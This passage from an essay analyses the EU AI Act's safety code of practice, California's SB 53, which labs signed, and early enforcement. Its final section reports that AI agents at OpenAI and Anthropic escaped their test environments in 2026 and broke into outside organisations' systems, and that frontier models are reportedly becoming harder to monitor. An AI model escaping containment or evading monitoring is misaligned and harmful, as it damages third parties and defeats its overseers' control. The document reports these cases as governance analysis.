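Papadatos also sees a crucial gap in how the code covers models used only for internal research. The code covers the development of a model that later goes on sale, and the report must describe how the company has used that model to build or test others. But a model that never reaches the EU market, directly or through a product, can be exempt from all these duties. For someone with Mowshowitz's priorities, this is a worse flaw than the vague wording, because a developer could lose control of a system before any customer has used it.

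### California's lighter version

California's SB 53 was still a bill in the week the code came out. Transformer described the bill's revised text as "an even lighter touch version" of the code. SB 53 has since become law, and it overlaps a good deal with the code.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, compares whom the laws cover. SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts training a model above its higher compute threshold, and has stricter rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Freshfields, a law firm, sets out the deadlines for reporting incidents. According to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, SB 53 gives whistleblowers new protection and the AI Act does not, although the EU already has strong general protections.

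| | The code's safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Outside testing before release | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary if necessary | Large developers must publish it |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

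SB 53 is better for outsiders who want to read a company's safety plans, but the code gives more people a chance to check whether the plans work, since it brings in independent testers and sends detailed results to a regulator. By Mowshowitz's standard, checking matters more, because a published plan does little good if nobody has checked the model.

American states have so far preferred the lighter approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, finds that the more ambitious state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Illinois's SB 315 goes a little further than California's law. According to METR, it adds annual independent audits from 2028, but these will check whether a company follows its procedures, not how dangerous its models are.

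## Which labs signed, and whether the code has been enforced

The code could do little for safety unless the companies with the most capable models agreed to follow it. Nearly all the big Western ones agreed within a month, which Mowshowitz called "the underreported story".

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. It also listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had signed only one chapter.

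| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

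The list is shorter than the first count, but it still includes all the large developers that signed in 2025. Many of the other signatories have little to do with frontier AI. Fastweb, for example, is an Italian telecoms company, and LINAGORA is a French open-source software firm. Companies like these may have no model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter does not apply to them.

Mowshowitz wrote that all the important AI companies except Meta supported the safety chapter. That was true of the leading American labs and Mistral, but no Chinese developer signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish the weights of strong models, which anyone in Europe can download. Given his worries about open weights, their absence is a bigger gap than he acknowledged. The Act still covers them if they put models on the EU market, but the Commission has less leverage over a company with few European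 customers.

Many more organisations have signed a separate code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. It has more than 180 signatories, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That code covers marking and labelling content such as deepfakes, and does not commit signatories to testing models for dangerous abilities.

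### What Mowshowitz made of the signatures

In a weekly post on AI governance around the start of August 2025, Mowshowitz said he thought the signatures considerably strengthened the labs' commitments and introduced a way to enforce them. He expected that even Anthropic would have to improve in some respects, and he was right, if only because of the gap on manipulation in Anthropic's policy.

He called Meta the "rogue state defector" and said it had once again shown that it cared nothing about safety, whether that meant keeping everyone from dying or more mundane safety. He then asked what "we" were going to do about it. Saying Meta cared nothing about safety is too harsh, because it had a published safety policy, though the policy left out loss of control. But Meta was the only leading American lab that refused to let a regulator hold it to the code's version of such a policy.

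He was much less critical of xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. He considers that chapter by far the most important, so he was content with a partial signature "as long as xAI is signing that and taking it seriously". He called xAI's refusal to sign the other chapters a "strange flex", since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all found them workable, and suggested that xAI might lack the skill to comply.

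This follows from his priorities, and a novelist whose books were in the training data would rank the chapters differently. His condition is also hard to check from outside, because most of the evidence of whether xAI takes the promise it signed seriously is in reports to the AI Office that the public doesn't see.

### The reasons companies gave

Meta explained its refusal on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also thought it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that want to build on them.

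Kaplan didn't name the measures he had in mind, but a good candidate is the safety chapter's requirement that companies normally use outside evaluators. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who must do the testing. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions both internal testing and independent external testing. Meta can fairly say that the code is stricter than the law on this point.

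The code may be less voluntary in practice than on paper, which would weaken the usual reply that nobody has to accept the stricter version. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers and saw the requests first-hand, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects a provider to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If officials really treat the code as the benchmark for everyone, Meta has gained less by refusing than it hoped, and its complaint about overreach has more force. Mowshowitz would presumably welcome officials using the code this way.

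xAI's reasons had nothing to do with safety. It said it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, but it considered the copyright provisions overreach and the other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation. The underlying duties remain. The European Commission says xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, worried that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He mentioned departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. Only the copyright concern is irrelevant to safety. Good testing before release takes time, and the AI Office can't check a company's work without seeing documents the company would rather keep private. The worry about secrets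 is reasonable, because a leak of those documents could help a competitor or an attacker, but it is more a reason for tight security at the AI Office than for sending the office fewer documents.

The broadest objection came from European industry. In early July 2025, a week before the code was published, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules, and wanted to delay both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused. Mistral then signed the code, which suggests that it could accept the rules even though it would have preferred a delay.

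Companies could fairly complain about uncertainty at that point, since their legal duties would begin in a month and the code still wasn't final. But a two-year pause would have left the most capable models without binding EU safety rules until August 2027.

A year later the executives got part of what they wanted, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules but not the rules for models. The delay is sixteen months for uses such as hiring and a year for AI inside regulated products. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the same amendment extended the AI Office's oversight to some systems built on general-purpose models.

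Mowshowitz assessed the code and its signatories in 2025, before the EU postponed part of the law and before enforcement began. By the standard he used then, the postponed part was less useful than what the EU kept, which was worth having.

### What Meta still has to do

A lab that refuses to sign the code must still meet all its duties under the Act. If Meta puts a new model above the compute threshold on the EU market, it has the same systemic-risk duties as Google. Meta has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 3.1-405B, which was already available before August 2025.

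Publishing the weights doesn't help Meta much either. The open-source exemption doesn't cover its largest models, and the smaller Llama models fail the Commission's licence test because their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

The law partly settles Mowshowitz's question about what to do with Meta. The AI Office can ask Meta for evidence and test its models, but it has no detailed promises from Meta to compare with the company's conduct, so it will have to argue from the Act's much vaguer wording.

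This also means that Mowshowitz gave the signatures slightly too much credit. The Act provides the enforcement mechanism, which applies to every provider. The Commission can fine a company for breaking its legal duties but not for breaking the code itself. A company that departs from the code can still try to show that it met those duties another way. Signing does make it easier to tell when a company has fallen short.

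### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained escalating powers on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists them as requesting information and documents, getting access to models for evaluation, requiring corrective or risk-reducing measures, and imposing fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code. Stan notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

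Fines are capped at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, though being shut out of the European market would probably hurt more.

Staffing is the obvious weakness. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just days before the powers took effect. Bengio and the other chairs had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. Outside experts can help judge evidence, but they can't replace full-time staff who can spend weeks on one company's test results. By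 October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Mätzler dates the office's first formal requests for information to 24 August, only three weeks after it gained the power to send them. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not say which companies received them.

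She gave more detail in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Mowshowitz had picked out external evaluation from the code a year earlier, so the officials' decision to ask about it in their first round is encouraging for his view.

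Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because the labs still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. The regulator is facing an old weakness of the code, which lets each company set its own acceptable level of risk. A taxonomy would help officials compare two labs, but they would still have to decide which one was being careless.

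In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to go beyond information requests where necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. Verification seems more urgent, since a regulator that can't tell whether a test result is accurate will rarely have grounds for a fine.

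### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations. These incidents are close to what Mowshowitz wants the law to prevent, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the first real test of the EU's rules.

Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked more questions. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

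On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Officials are therefore no longer accepting whatever the labs offer, but they have not yet accused either company of breaking the law.

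They may also run into a legal obstacle, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, also quotes him as saying that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He considered it a stretch to claim that a company has put an escaped agent into service.

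An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab.

The comparison makes good sense as policy. Research is left alone because it stays in the laboratory, and that reason no longer applies once an agent is inside somebody else's computers. The comparison is weaker as a reading of the Act's text. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, which is different from harming a business that operates in the market. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents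 to break into other organisations.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. It would be odd to require that and then ignore what happened during development. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest if the company was already selling the model in the EU when the agent escaped, or began selling it there later, and much weaker if the model is never released.

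OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to the safety chapter, so the Commission could also compare what happened with the chapter's rules on development and security. To fine either company, it would still have to show a breach of the Act, and the company could challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

The outcome matters more for Mowshowitz's main worry than for most other uses of the Act. If Scannell's reading prevails, the Commission would have no power under the Act to punish a developer that lost control of a model during testing, unless the model was already on the market.
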